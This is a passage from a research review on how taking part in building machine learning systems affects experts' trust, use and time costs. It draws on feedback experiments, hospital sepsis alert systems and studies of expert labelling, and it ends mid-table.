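The text experiments offer a partial test. Whether a passage comes from a history book is a matter of fact, and one group corrected the program's answers to that question without choosing any words. If correcting facts reduces trust, this group should have trusted the program less than the group that only reviewed it, but there was no significant difference. The test isn't decisive, because correcting an answer takes no effort when there are only two topics, whereas redrawing a box takes some. The results would therefore fit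 an explanation based on effort at least as well as one based on subjectivity.

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger evidence against the subjectivity explanation. Each of its two experiments had 180 participants, all online workers. They imagined using a model to sort their boss's emails into hockey and baseball, the same two topics as in EluciDebug, and reviewed its answers on 20 emails. Some could give the model no feedback, some corrected or confirmed its answers, and some told it which three words in each email should matter. Half also saw the three words that had influenced the model most.

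In the first experiment, the model had learned from only 16 emails and was right about 76% of the time. Both the participants who corrected its answers and those who chose words trusted it more than those who gave no feedback. Whether an email is about hockey is a matter of fact, like whether a box contains a face, so correcting facts can evidently raise trust as well as lower it.

The timing of the expected improvement may be part of the reason. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the model would learn from their feedback once they had finished all 20 emails. They then asked participants whether they would trust it to sort their boss's emails, without showing them any of its new answers. Those who had given feedback were therefore rating a model they thought was about to learn from it. The people correcting faces believed that the system had already learned twice, and they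 could see that it still made mistakes.

The questions also differed between the studies. Two of the three statements about the face detector were about how well it performed, and participants had just spent several minutes watching it perform badly. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked about trusting the model with a future task. Their other results suggest that this difference matters. Participants who chose words for the weak model thought it was less accurate than participants who gave no feedback did, much like the people who corrected faces in 2020, but they trusted it more and expected it to improve more. Nobody has tested this directly, but giving detailed feedback may make people both more aware of a model's faults and more hopeful about its future. If so, the effect on trust depends on which of these a questionnaire measures.

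Their hopes were reasonable, because when the researchers later trained the weak model on each person's feedback, its accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 83.6% with corrected answers and 86.2% with chosen words. But 47% of the people who had given no feedback also expected the model to improve, and some of them thought it would learn from its mistakes by itself. Experts who work briefly on a model may also expect it to keep improving after they stop.

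### Explanations without a way to respond

With the weak model, seeing the influential words made people trust it less and feel more frustrated. The words were often poor ones, so the explanations exposed the model's bad reasoning. Since explanations lowered trust and feedback raised it, the worst combination was an explanation with no way to give feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues had predicted that explanations would be especially frustrating for people who couldn't correct the model, but they found no significant evidence of this. Explanations seem to have frustrated people about equally whether or not they could give feedback, and feedback offset only some of the harm.

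The second experiment used a model that had learned from 200 emails and was right 94% of the time. Neither explanations nor feedback had a clear overall effect on trust in this model. However, people who had to choose words without seeing the model's own trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanation. They may not have seen why a model that was nearly always right needed their help, or what kind. Feedback also improved this model's accuracy much less, by only 0.7 points with corrected answers and 1.4 points with chosen words.

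The weak model was wrong about one email in four, and people who saw why had good reason to trust it less. It would be a mistake for a developer to hide the model's explanations to keep users happy.

### Is more trust better?

Higher trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it, and simple measures of trust can't show whether it does. As a made-up example, suppose three doctors each receive 100 yes-or-no predictions from a model that gets 80 of them right.

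| Doctor | Follows the model when it is right | Follows it when it is wrong | Total times she follows it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 68 |
| C | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 92 |

Doctor A trusts the model completely. Doctors B and C both follow it 80 times, but B overrules it more or less at random, while C usually knows when it is wrong. Counting how often they follow the model would not distinguish B from C, and a questionnaire might not either, so some researchers count how often people agree with a model's wrong answers. None of the experiments on feedback compared contributors with non-contributors in this way, so they can't show whether participation helps people recognise when a model is wrong.

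Several of the studies did compare trust with reliability, though more crudely. The 2020 face experiment compared people's estimates of the system's accuracy with its actual accuracy, and the researchers later described those who made corrections as underestimating the system. In the text experiments, people in every group thought the program was getting more accurate when it wasn't, so people made this mistake even without giving feedback.

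Every forecast had a right answer, so Dietvorst and colleagues could check whether relying on the model helped people. Those who could adjust the model used it more, made smaller errors and earned more than those who could not. Using it more helped because the model forecast better than they did. In the second round of the third study, people who chose to rely on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether people would be just as willing to use a bad model if they could adjust it.

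In the first round of that study, participants who could adjust the model's forecasts freely made significantly larger errors than those who had to accept them unchanged. Their changes must have done more harm than good on average, so, unlike doctor C, they could not tell which forecasts needed changing. Participants who could change forecasts by at most 10 percentiles made errors about as large as the model's own. The control that made people willing to use the model was therefore useful mainly because it let them change the forecasts only slightly.

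Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested directly whether trust rises and falls with a model's quality. They asked 36 online workers to train models that predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. Unlike the models in the experiments with faces and textbooks, these learned from each answer. Each participant labelled 20 cases for a model that had barely started learning and 20 for one that had already learned from 200. Afterwards, the early models were right about 65% of the time on test data and the later ones about 80%.

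In Ghai and colleagues' study, a third of the participants only supplied labels, a third also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a chart of the features behind it. Eight questions measured trust, including whether people would rely on the model and whether they found it predictable. Compared with people who only supplied labels, those who saw the charts trusted the early model less and favoured the later one by a wider margin. Seeing predictions without charts did not have this effect. Explanations had a similar effect on the students who watched Teso and Kersting's recordings, but Ghai's participants were training a model themselves.

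The charts helped only some people judge individual predictions. With explanations, people who had done well in 20 practice cases gave more accurate labels, while those who had done badly gave less accurate ones and were more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. So the same explanations could help people tell a poor model from a better one but also lead some of them to accept a model's mistakes. These results need repeating, because each group had only 12 people and there were many possible combinations to test. The experiment also can't show whether contributing affects trust, because everyone contributed.

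Labelling data for a model can give people too low an opinion of it, because active learning favours uncertain cases, on which the model makes more mistakes. In the study, among people who could see the later model's predictions, labels agreed with those predictions only 56% to 60% of the time, although the model was right about 80% of the time on ordinary cases. A radiologist who spent a week labelling such uncertain cases could reasonably conclude that a good model was barely better than guessing. Showing her some randomly chosen cases as well would give her a fairer picture.

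### Who the participants were

Nearly all the participants in these studies were online workers or students. Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory participants averaged 22 years old. The researchers usually chose tasks that need no training, such as finding faces, so that people would know when the system was wrong. Ghai and colleagues' participants had to judge incomes, which they learned to do from a page of census statistics and the practice cases.

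Experts might respond differently, but the direction is unclear. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who knew a field were more likely than novices to check a system's outputs before deciding whether to rely on it. Ghai and colleagues' results also suggest that knowing the task protects people from being misled by explanations. But specialists may be more irritated than online workers by having to correct mistakes they consider elementary. Dietvorst and colleagues write that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

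Experts also work under different conditions. The sessions with faces and textbooks averaged 11 to 24 minutes, and participants did not have to use the system afterwards. A doctor who helps to build a model may work on it for months and then have to explain its mistakes to patients. She may also know something that is missing from the data, as the pneumonia doctors did about asthma. She can then check whether the developers acted on it, and her trust would presumably depend on what she found.

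## Do practitioners who help build a system go on to trust and use it?

Advocates of expert participation hope it will have a lasting effect on trust, which a twenty-minute experiment on feedback can't measure. In *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology*, Hoebers, Wee and colleagues (2024) want cancer doctors to learn enough about AI to help develop it, and suggest that this knowledge may also increase the doctors' trust, but they did not test this. Testing it would require following practitioners, the people whose work a model is meant to support, until they had used the finished system for some time.

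Field studies can follow professionals long enough to see whether they go on to trust and use a system they helped build, but there is no second system to compare it with, because a hospital doesn't also build a version without its nurses' help. The people who join a project may also have liked the idea from the start, in which case their later enthusiasm is weak evidence that taking part increased their trust.

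### Sepsis Watch

Clinicians, statisticians and engineers worked on Sepsis Watch for more than two years before Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced it in November 2018. Its model estimates every hour how likely each patient in the emergency department is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. Nurses from the rapid response team, which normally helps deteriorating patients elsewhere in the hospital, watch the estimates on a tablet. If a patient is at high risk or already meets the criteria for sepsis, a nurse reads the patient's record and phones the emergency physician.

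*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways staff shaped the system. Clinicians chose the thresholds and time windows that define sepsis. Clinical leaders cared more about avoiding false alarms than about interpreting the model, which left the developers free to use a neural network. The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Nurses also met repeatedly with the designers of the tablet application, and its second version dropped a "snooze" function that had hidden patients for 12 hours.

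Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed 15 of the clinicians in early 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The nurses trusted the model more than the physicians did, and more of them had helped to develop the system, but the two groups also differed in many other ways.

| | Nurses | Emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Number interviewed | 8 | 7 |
| Number who had helped develop the system | 3 | 1 |
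| Preparation | extensive training in person | faculty meetings and emails |
| Contact with the system | ran it on a tablet | received phone calls from the nurses |
| Evidence that it worked | data from the project team | several asked for feedback on cases |
| Trust in the model | higher | lower |

Any of these differences could explain the nurses' greater trust. Comparing the three nurses who had helped with the five who had not would be more informative, since all eight did the same job. Sandhu and colleagues don't make this comparison, and they identify the people they quote only by profession. They do report that nurses took pride in their new role, especially because they had helped design the programme. This is fairly direct evidence that participation affected their pride in the job, but not that it affected their trust in the model. Sandhu and colleagues also warn that the clinicians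 who had helped may have described the system too favourably.

The physicians' lower trust may have been partly warranted. One offered to bet that every order for blood cultures would bring a phone call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. This suspicion was plausible, because the developers had included clinicians' own actions, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, among the model's inputs after finding that they improved its predictions. If a doctor's own order sets off the warning, she learns little from it. Two years of work with clinicians had not removed this problem.

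Sendak and colleagues report that the nurses used the application continuously throughout the pilot. They don't give a rate of use, but it would be weak evidence of trust anyway, because nurses had to watch the tablet as part of their duties and hand it to the next shift. Physicians reported that even when they didn't believe a warning, they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

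### TREWS

Clinicians had more choice about responding to TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed to detect sepsis. Its alerts appear in the electronic health record, where clinicians can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information is available. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals, and that clinicians evaluated 89% of them, 73% within three hours. According to the paper, users of most such systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff, as Duke did.

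Clinicians evaluated almost every alert and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated, or about a third of all alerts. Checking an alert therefore didn't mean they believed it. Frequent rejection would be appropriate if many of the alerts were false.

Henry and colleagues also interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at one of the hospitals. The clinicians came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and learning how researchers had validated it. They also valued being able to question the developers and adjust the system to their own patients. None fully understood the machine learning, and they didn't think understanding it would change their decisions. This is some evidence that doctors don't need technical knowledge to trust a model.

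The effect of participation on trust is hard to isolate because participation can also change the system. After early feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team, the developers delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so that a doctor could verify the problem at the bedside. Clinicians might have trusted the system more because the developers had listened to them, or because the alerts had become easier to check, which would also have helped doctors who had never met the developers. The interviews can't separate these two effects.

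TREWS had other advantages too. It replaced an older alert that staff disliked, partly because the alert kept flagging the same patients after the diagnosis was clear, and one physician called it "irritating". The hospital held educational sessions, and the developers attended staff meetings. The interviews included only people who had used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to talk about it, so they may have missed the system's strongest critics. The paper's listed affiliations also include Bayesian Health, a clinical AI company.

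*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, compares TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system that missed two thirds of cases in practice. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary says that involving clinicians from the outset appears to be a major reason for TREWS's better results, but it also says that the systems differ in their training data, the outcome they predict, their setting and their institutional support. Comparing two systems can't show how much each of these factors mattered. Staff would also have had good reason to ignore alerts from a model that missed most cases, regardless of who had helped to build it.

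*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review, lists frequent false alarms and low precision among professionals' reasons for rejecting other sepsis alerts. If practitioners help developers reduce false alarms, their colleagues may trust the alerts without caring how they were developed.

### How a hospital could separate these effects

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of its 11 studies had measured what happened to patients or their care after a hospital introduced a sepsis alert. One, a randomised trial in Thailand, found that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. A trial like this tests whether an alert helps, but not whether clinicians' part in designing it made a difference.

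A hospital could test how participation affects practitioners by asking for volunteers to join a design team and choosing some of them at random. It could later compare how the chosen volunteers and the rest used the finished system. Both groups would have been keen enough to volunteer, and both would have the same system and training. This experiment would not show whether the volunteers had improved the system, because both groups would be using the same version.

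The comparison should also measure whether people rely on the model at the right times. In *When performance is not enough*, Roller, Burchardt and colleagues (2023) had eight physicians estimate kidney transplant patients' risk of severe infection from the records alone, and then do the same for other patients with a model's estimate beside the records. Researchers could give this test to physicians who had helped build such a model and to colleagues who had not, and see which group used the model better.

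### Attitudes and results in older research

Researchers studied whether users should help develop software long before hospitals adopted machine learning. Jun He and William King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined the results of 82 studies. They found that participation was "minimally-to-moderately beneficial" overall, with stronger effects on people's attitudes and behaviour than on productivity.

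This pattern limits what we can conclude from the sepsis interviews. Clinicians who say they like a system they helped design may be right that participation improved their attitude to it, but we can't infer that participation improved patient care by as much. Surveys can also make the link between participation and attitudes look stronger than it is, because people who are enthusiastic about a project may remember contributing more to it as well as rate it more highly.

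He and King also compared their results with research on participation in management. The effects on attitudes were similar, but those on productivity were smaller in software projects. They conclude that developers should design participation around their goal. Users need to feel personally involved if the goal is acceptance, and to share knowledge that the developers lack if the goal is better results. A project could easily achieve one without the other. For example, hospital staff might feel involved because they meet the developers every month, even if nobody mentions that other hospitals use a diagnostic code differently.

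The effect may also depend on who takes part. *An Empirical Test of the Contingency Approach to User Participation* (Saleem, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment and a field survey. People who considered themselves more expert in the work than others were unlikely to accept a system unless they had substantially influenced its design, while those who did not were likely to accept it regardless of their influence. If this holds for machine learning, experiments with online workers will underestimate how much influence matters to senior doctors.

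Saleem's finding is consistent with the reaction of the emergency physicians at Duke. Only one of the seven had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, and they thought that doctors at large academic hospitals like theirs were particularly good at recognising sepsis and that the system would be more useful elsewhere. But they also complained about the phone calls and the blood cultures, so their reaction doesn't confirm the theory.

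### Experts who trust a model they did not build

Some experts readily trust a model they did not help build. The VOCAL-Penn score estimates how likely a patient with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) is to die or suffer liver failure after an operation, and more than 15,000 people use it each year. Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025), in *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, interviewed 22 clinicians about it, 15 of them liver specialists. Eighteen already knew the score and nine used it regularly.

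These clinicians gave reasons for trust that they could assess from outside the project. They recognised the score's inputs as medically relevant, and they knew that researchers had tested it in other health systems and found it more accurate than an older calculator. Some also cared about how many patients it was based on. The clinicians also had reservations, because the original data came from military veterans and included few women, and because one input, a rating of the patient's general fitness for surgery, depends on who assigns it.

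The interviews were about using a finished tool, so it is unsurprising that helping to build it did not emerge as a theme, and its absence doesn't show that taking part would have made no difference. The interviews were also not a neutral test of the score, since the interviewers came from the University of Pennsylvania, the "Penn" in its name, and began by demonstrating it. But they show that evidence from elsewhere can lead specialists to trust a tool, which is useful because most doctors will never have the chance to help build the models they use.

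The liver specialists wanted to understand what went into the score, whereas the users of TREWS were content not to know how it worked. This may be because the models have different purposes. A doctor can check a sepsis alert by examining the patient, but she can't check a forecast of an operation's outcome beforehand, so she has to judge it by its inputs and its track record.

Saleem's theory would predict more resistance from liver specialists, who surely consider themselves experts. A possible explanation, which no study has tested, is that they need a say in a system that changes their working day but not in a calculator they can consult for a minute and ignore.

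Expertise alone doesn't seem to determine whether someone trusts a model, although some of the evidence is extremely thin. In *Trust in Prediction Models*, Ooge and Verbert (2021) showed food price forecasts to four men who worked in food and agriculture and had similar experience of predictive modelling. None had helped build the model. They rated their trust eight times, on a scale from 0 to 24, as they saw more information about the model's predictions and uncertainty. Two gave generally high ratings and two gave low ones.

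Ooge and Verbert present this as a pilot study and call for larger ones. Four people are too few to estimate how many such experts would trust the model. Even if three quarters of them would, a random group of four would split evenly about one time in five (6 × 0.75² × 0.25² = 0.21). The model was also only an illustration, which fitted a simple curve to past prices and extended it for five years, so the two sceptics may have been right to doubt it.

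The interviews from the pilot are more useful than its scores. People may judge a model by who made it before they know whether it works. One man trusted the forecasts partly because he assumed the researchers were competent. Another would have found them more reliable if they had come from an official body such as the World Bank.

### Does one expert's involvement persuade others?

Duke relied on this tendency. In the four weeks before the launch, the lead statisticians and developers had little contact with frontline staff. The physicians and nurses who had worked on Sepsis Watch promoted it to their peers as a home-grown solution to a problem at the hospital. Sendak and colleagues call these clinicians crucial to building trust, but they didn't measure how staff felt before and after hearing from them. The hospital was also training nurses and meeting weekly with clinical leaders at the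 time.

The TREWS interviews offer some support for this. Many clinicians said they used the system because a colleague or department head had endorsed it, but that person hadn't necessarily helped to build it. A respected doctor who had only used TREWS for a few months might have been just as persuasive, or more so, because she would have had no work of her own to defend.

Involving one profession in designing a system may also fail to persuade another. The rapid response nurses at Duke had rarely worked with the emergency physicians before the project. One nurse said the physicians didn't know who the nurses were or what they did, which made it hard to suggest starting antibiotics. When the calls began, some physicians worried that ignoring a warning could expose them to a lawsuit. The nurses' part in designing the system evidently did not reassure them, though relations between the two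 groups improved with time.

Duke's team found that frontline clinicians cared about individual patients, while managers responded to statistics. Several physicians said they would trust the model more if they heard about cases it had caught and they had missed. Such cases are better evidence for a sceptical colleague than an endorsement, provided she also hears about the model's misses and false alarms. Someone who helped build a model may know exactly where it fails, but colleagues can come to trust it on her recommendation without learning this.

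### Consultation that changes nothing

A sceptic could argue that hospitals consult staff mainly to win their acceptance. On this view, developers hold meetings but build what they had already planned, and the hospital can then announce that clinicians helped to design the system. He and King's results fit this argument, since participation improved attitudes more than productivity. Some of the Duke team's work could also look like marketing, since the team described Sepsis Watch as a "tool" and avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in every presentation and message.

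Symbolic consultation probably won't win the trust of the experts consulted, but it could still mislead their colleagues. Experts in Saleem's study wanted substantive influence, and people in the psychology studies of having a say lost trust in decision-makers who ignored them. A colleague who sees the names of ten doctors on a project, however, can't tell whether the developers took their advice.

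The results of *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development* (Hunton and Beeler, 1997) are unsafe to rely on. The paper reports an experiment that followed 516 clerical workers for 19 months while their employer developed an accounting application. Asking workers for their views without giving them influence reportedly improved their attitudes but not their performance, while workers with real influence gained most on both. Provost Michael Page of Hunton's former employer, Bentley University, announced that an investigation had found Hunton had falsified data in two papers, and Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) describes the retractions that followed. This does not prove that the 1997 data were false, but other researchers need to confirm the finding.

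A better reply to the sceptic is to list what changed because of the consultation, such as the delayed TREWS alerts. Sepsis Watch also changed, both during its design and afterwards. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call about a patient once the physician had ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

Many developers don't consult practitioners even as a formality. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 68 studies, published from 2012 to 2021, on making medical imaging models transparent.

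| What the studies reported | Number of 68 |
|---|---|
| Research into users' needs before building the model | 0 |
| Authors from both medicine and engineering | 33 |
| Who the intended users were | 30 |
| An evaluation with those users | 3 |

These figures describe what researchers published, and some researchers may have consulted doctors without mentioning it. The clinicians in the 33 mixed teams presumably influenced the work as authors. But a radiologist who co-writes a paper on a model knows far more about it than the radiologists who might later use it, so her understanding of the model is weak evidence that they can understand it.

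Chen and colleagues propose grading how well developers know their users. A single survey or round of interviews ranks near the bottom, below published evidence such as clinical guidelines, because developers may ask the wrong questions and users get no chance to correct the conclusions. Repeated exchanges throughout development rank highest. This standard would help expose symbolic consultation, since developers would have to go back to the same doctors and show them what they had done with the advice.

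## How much time and complexity does expert participation add?

Consulting the same doctors throughout a project takes time they could spend on patients. Studies record this time so differently that comparing them takes some guesswork, but the range is clearly wide, from 20 minutes per expert to more than a year of meetings.

### What clinicians' hours bought

The prostate cancer features were among the slowest to produce. *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) describes meetings every two weeks for over a year, where clinicians and data scientists discussed the disease and read patients' notes together. Pathologists also had to help extract the details from each patient's biopsy report, because the reports used different names for the regions of the prostate and several ways of stating that a core contained no cancer.

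The paper gives no total. If the three oncologists and four data scientists on the team all attended 26 one-hour meetings, the meetings alone would have taken 182 person-hours, 78 of them the oncologists'. The team later estimated that its automatic system, SNOW, cut expert effort about 48-fold. SNOW needed five hours of clinicians' oversight, so the manual work must have taken about 240 hours, or more than an hour and a half per patient. It isn't clear whether the 240 hours include the meetings.

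Digitale and colleagues report that the 25 clinicians who rated rules for the ventilator model took a median of 19.9 minutes each. That is about 8.3 hours in total if the average was close to the median.

| | Prostate cancer features | Ventilator rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | about 240 hours | about 8.3 hours |
| Gain in AUC | 0.080 | 0.007 |
| Patients used to measure the gain | same hospital | external unit |
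| Gain per ten expert hours | 0.003 | 0.008 |

By this measure, rating rules was more than twice as productive as extracting features. But the prostate figure is based on 11 relapses, and the ventilator model's AUC fell by 0.003 in the unit where the researchers trained it. The last row is also an average, so it is little help in predicting what another ten hours would add. Deleting a single rule produced most of the ventilator gain, so a second survey of the same kind would probably add much less.

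The survey might also have taken less of the clinicians' time. Using only the 12 senior doctors' ratings hardly changed the results, and those ratings took about four hours in total. But 19.9 minutes for 46 rules is 26 seconds per rule. That may be too little, since the clinicians seem to have misread at least one rule. Fewer clinicians with more time for each rule might have done better, though nobody tested this.

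These sums count only the experts' time. Digitale and colleagues also had to turn the records of 1,436 intubations into 56,378 four-hour periods and generate the rules, but they would have needed to do that for a model without experts too. Involving experts meant they also had to calculate typical values for every subgroup, write the survey, recruit clinicians, analyse their disagreements, and refit and compare seven versions of the model. The paper doesn't report how long any of this took, but the extra work could easily have taken more than eight hours.

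### Simpler models, more complicated projects

Expert participation can make a model simpler but the project more complicated. Clinicians' choice of laboratory tests removed more than 40% of the weights from the severe asthma model. A model that needs 11 tests instead of 42 should also be easier to maintain, because fewer inputs can go missing or change units. However, someone had to review 753 patterns by hand to produce the simpler model.

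An algorithm can often do most of the simplifying. In the early warning system that Wang, Gu and colleagues built for intensive care, LASSO removed 2,809 rules without expert help, and the expert stage removed another 209. Three experts each scored the 389 rules that LASSO had left, before the panel of 15 began its revisions. Those 1,167 judgements would take more than eight hours at the ventilator clinicians' pace. If the only aim is a shorter list of rules, a developer should let the algorithm shorten it as far as possible before asking anyone to read it.

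Building a model usually takes several rounds of changes, and each one may require another conversation with an expert. In *How Developers Iterate on Machine Learning Workflows*, Xin, Ma and colleagues estimated the number of rounds behind 105 applied papers published in 2016. In every field except computer vision, researchers reported more changes to how they prepared the data than to the model. About a third of the papers used features based on knowledge of the field. The true number of rounds was probably higher, because papers tend to leave out failed attempts.

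Every round also creates a new version to test and store. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people from startups, public bodies and other organisations with fewer resources than the largest technology companies. One startup retrained its model whenever it collected more videos of dogs, and the model's performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. Larger companies often train a model several times and keep the best result, but this startup couldn't afford to. It could store every version only because Google had given it cloud credit.

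This instability makes expert corrections harder to evaluate. If a vet corrects some labels and the retrained model gets worse, the corrections may be wrong or the training run may have been unlucky. A company can't find out which unless it can retrain the model or go back to the old version.

### Asking experts about disputed cases

Developers can save experts' time by asking them only about cases that are difficult for computers. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* on a codebook, a set of written instructions for labelling text. Language models used it to label what maths tutors said to pupils as one of 29 teaching moves or "none". Two experts, both experienced maths teachers with doctorates, had written a first version and then spent six months improving it. Each week they labelled new transcripts separately, discussed their disagreements and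 revised the instructions.

The researchers then went back to the first version to see whether they could improve it faster. Six language models from different companies used it to label 6,595 remarks that the experts had not seen. The researchers measured disagreement about each remark with entropy, as in active learning, but calculated it from the six models' votes and divided it by log₂ 6. This measure, D, is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they all differ. If three models choose one label and three another, D is 0.39. If four agree and the other two each choose a different label, D is 0.48. D therefore ranks remarks that attract many labels above those that split the models evenly between two.

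Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the disputed remarks to revise the codebook, with three kinds of help from the experts. The experts edited its drafts, answered 72 questions about the boundaries between labels, or labelled 120 disputed remarks and explained each choice. The researchers tested every version of the codebook on 4,032 remarks that the experts had labelled during the original six months.

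| How the codebook was revised | Hours per expert | Accuracy | Mental effort, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not revised | | 53.4% | |
| By the language model alone | 0 | 53.1% | |
| Experts edited the model's drafts | 0.9 | 52.0% or 53.7% | 5 |
| Experts answered questions (best version) | 3.0 | 60.5% | 7 |
| Experts labelled remarks and explained why | 2.8 | 64.9% | 3.5 |
| Experts revised it over six months | about 300 | 57.8% | |

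The two figures for editing depend on whether the labels that the experts hadn't reviewed kept their old instructions or took the language model's.

Three hours of expert time cannot be assumed to replace 300, and He and colleagues warn that the two times are not directly comparable. The same two experts did the short tasks after finishing the six months of work, so their labels and explanations drew on what they had learned. They also did the labelling task last, after practising on the other two. Someone new to the transcripts might have done much worse. The 300 hours are also the experts' own estimate from memory and cover the whole labelling project, which produced the test set as well as the codebook.

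The six-month codebook may have scored lower partly because the experts wrote it for people. A useful control would have been to have GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite that version for other language models. The study also had no version based on randomly chosen remarks. The largest gains were on the labels the models disagreed on most, which is encouraging, but random selection has often matched more sophisticated methods in active learning, so the comparison is still worth making.

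A method based on disagreement will also miss any mistake that all six models share, because the expert reads only the remarks on which the models disagree.

He and colleagues also worry that experts who revise a codebook in hours have less time to learn about their data. Examining cases and arguing about them improves the experts' understanding as well as the instructions. The study couldn't measure this loss because its experts had already learned about their data. He and colleagues think the loss matters little if the experts know the field and only want accurate labels, but could be serious if the project also aims to understand the data. They suggest that a small set of difficult cases might teach experts faster than a large ordinary set, but they haven't tested this.

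### Mental effort and fatigue

Tasks that take the same time can differ in how tiring they are. Answering questions took He's experts about as long as labelling remarks, but they gave the questions the highest possible score for mental effort. They also gave the questions 7 out of 7 for bringing up distinctions they had not considered, compared with 5.5 for labelling and 5 for editing. The effort may therefore have been worthwhile for a team still working out its categories. These scores come from only two people, so they are little more than anecdotal evidence.

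Whether experts find editing tiring seems to depend on the alternative. Choi, Lee and colleagues (*In-Place Feedback*, 2025) asked 15 people who had each written at least one scientific paper in English to improve a language model's summaries of papers they knew well. In one condition, they told the model in a chat what to change, and it rewrote the whole summary. In another, they corrected the text themselves and deleted whatever depended on the mistake, and the model continued from there. In a third, they could use either method for each correction. Sessions lasted 90 minutes.

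Participants rated direct editing above chat on all five questions, with the widest gap on fatigue. They complained that in chat the model repeated mistakes they had corrected and changed parts they liked, so they had to reread everything each time. Editing was less helpful when they knew something was wrong but not how to fix it. They rated having both methods highest, although some found choosing between them a small burden, and several edited by default and used chat only as a fallback. These ratings don't measure the accuracy of the summaries or the time spent on them.

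The experts refined the model's output but did not help build the model, and its weights stayed the same. So an expert who corrected one summary would have to correct the same kind of mistake in the next. The finding about fatigue should still interest developers who collect corrections for training, since a tired expert will probably give worse ones.

More control can also draw people away from useful work. In the email experiment with EluciDebug, participants who could adjust the model's words labelled only about a quarter as many messages as the others. This left their model with far fewer labels to learn from, though they had not necessarily lost interest. *Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a novice for whom automated model-building software improved performance by a few percentage points but increased development time, because it showed so many unfamiliar types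 of model that exploring them by hand became a distraction.

Explanations take effort to read as well. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, gave 23 healthcare professionals a finished model's advice on whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Explanations made the model more work to use for a substantial number of them, and did not significantly improve their satisfaction or trust. These professionals had not helped to build the model, but an expert who corrects a model's reasons has to read similar explanations and then respond to them.

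This evidence doesn't show that control generally makes people less engaged. Choi's participants were most satisfied when they had the most options. The problem seems to arise when a tool requires people to make decisions that are unnecessary or that they can't make well.

### Who does the extra work

In the organisations Hopkins and Booth studied, the work often fell to people outside the development team. Five of the 17 interviewees relied on a person to catch the model's mistakes after release, by overriding its decisions or ceasing to use it. Two thought users could do this without special tools. Hopkins and Booth find the trend troubling, because people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone. Development looks like less work under this arrangement because a doctor or a customer does the checking.

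Experts who labeled data often disagreed, and four companies had developed complicated routines for reaching consensus. Communication was also difficult. An analyst at a city government found that people with little understanding of data distrusted the results, while experts who knew too much about the technology tried to anticipate problems with the analysis instead of explaining what they needed.

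Automation still leaves much of this work to people. Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who used automatic model-building software in their jobs. On average, they spent about half their time preparing data, and did about 80% of the preparation tasks by hand. For example, someone still had to decide how to fill in missing values, which depends on why they are missing. More than half of those who created features did so by hand. Some found the software inadequate for this, while others thought it could not replace knowledge of the field.

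The software did save time elsewhere. One user examined 50 models in the time a team working by hand had needed for two or three. The user also valued the reports that the software wrote automatically for legal compliance. Similar automation could help a project that wants a record of every expert's changes.

Both sets of interviews are from 2021 or earlier. Language model agents can now do some of the preparation, as SNOW did with clinical notes, so people probably do a smaller share of it by hand. Experts may spend more of their time checking what the agents produce.

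### Is another expert hour worth more than more data?

Several of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees had badly misjudged how much data they would need. A developer can estimate this more reliably by training the model on a quarter, a half and all of the available data and comparing the results. Suppose the AUC is 0.756 with 1,000 patients, 0.772 with 2,000 and 0.780 with 4,000. The first doubling added 0.016 and the second added 0.008, so another 4,000 patients might add about 0.004.

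The same approach works for expert contributions. After a pilot of perhaps ten hours, the developer trains the model with none, half and all of what the experts provided, keeping everything else the same. If the second half added little, ten more hours of the same work probably won't add much either. The developer then divides each expected gain by its full cost, including the staff time spent preparing the survey and retraining the model. The figures below are invented.

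| Option | Cost in dollars | Expected gain in AUC | Gain per 1,000 dollars |
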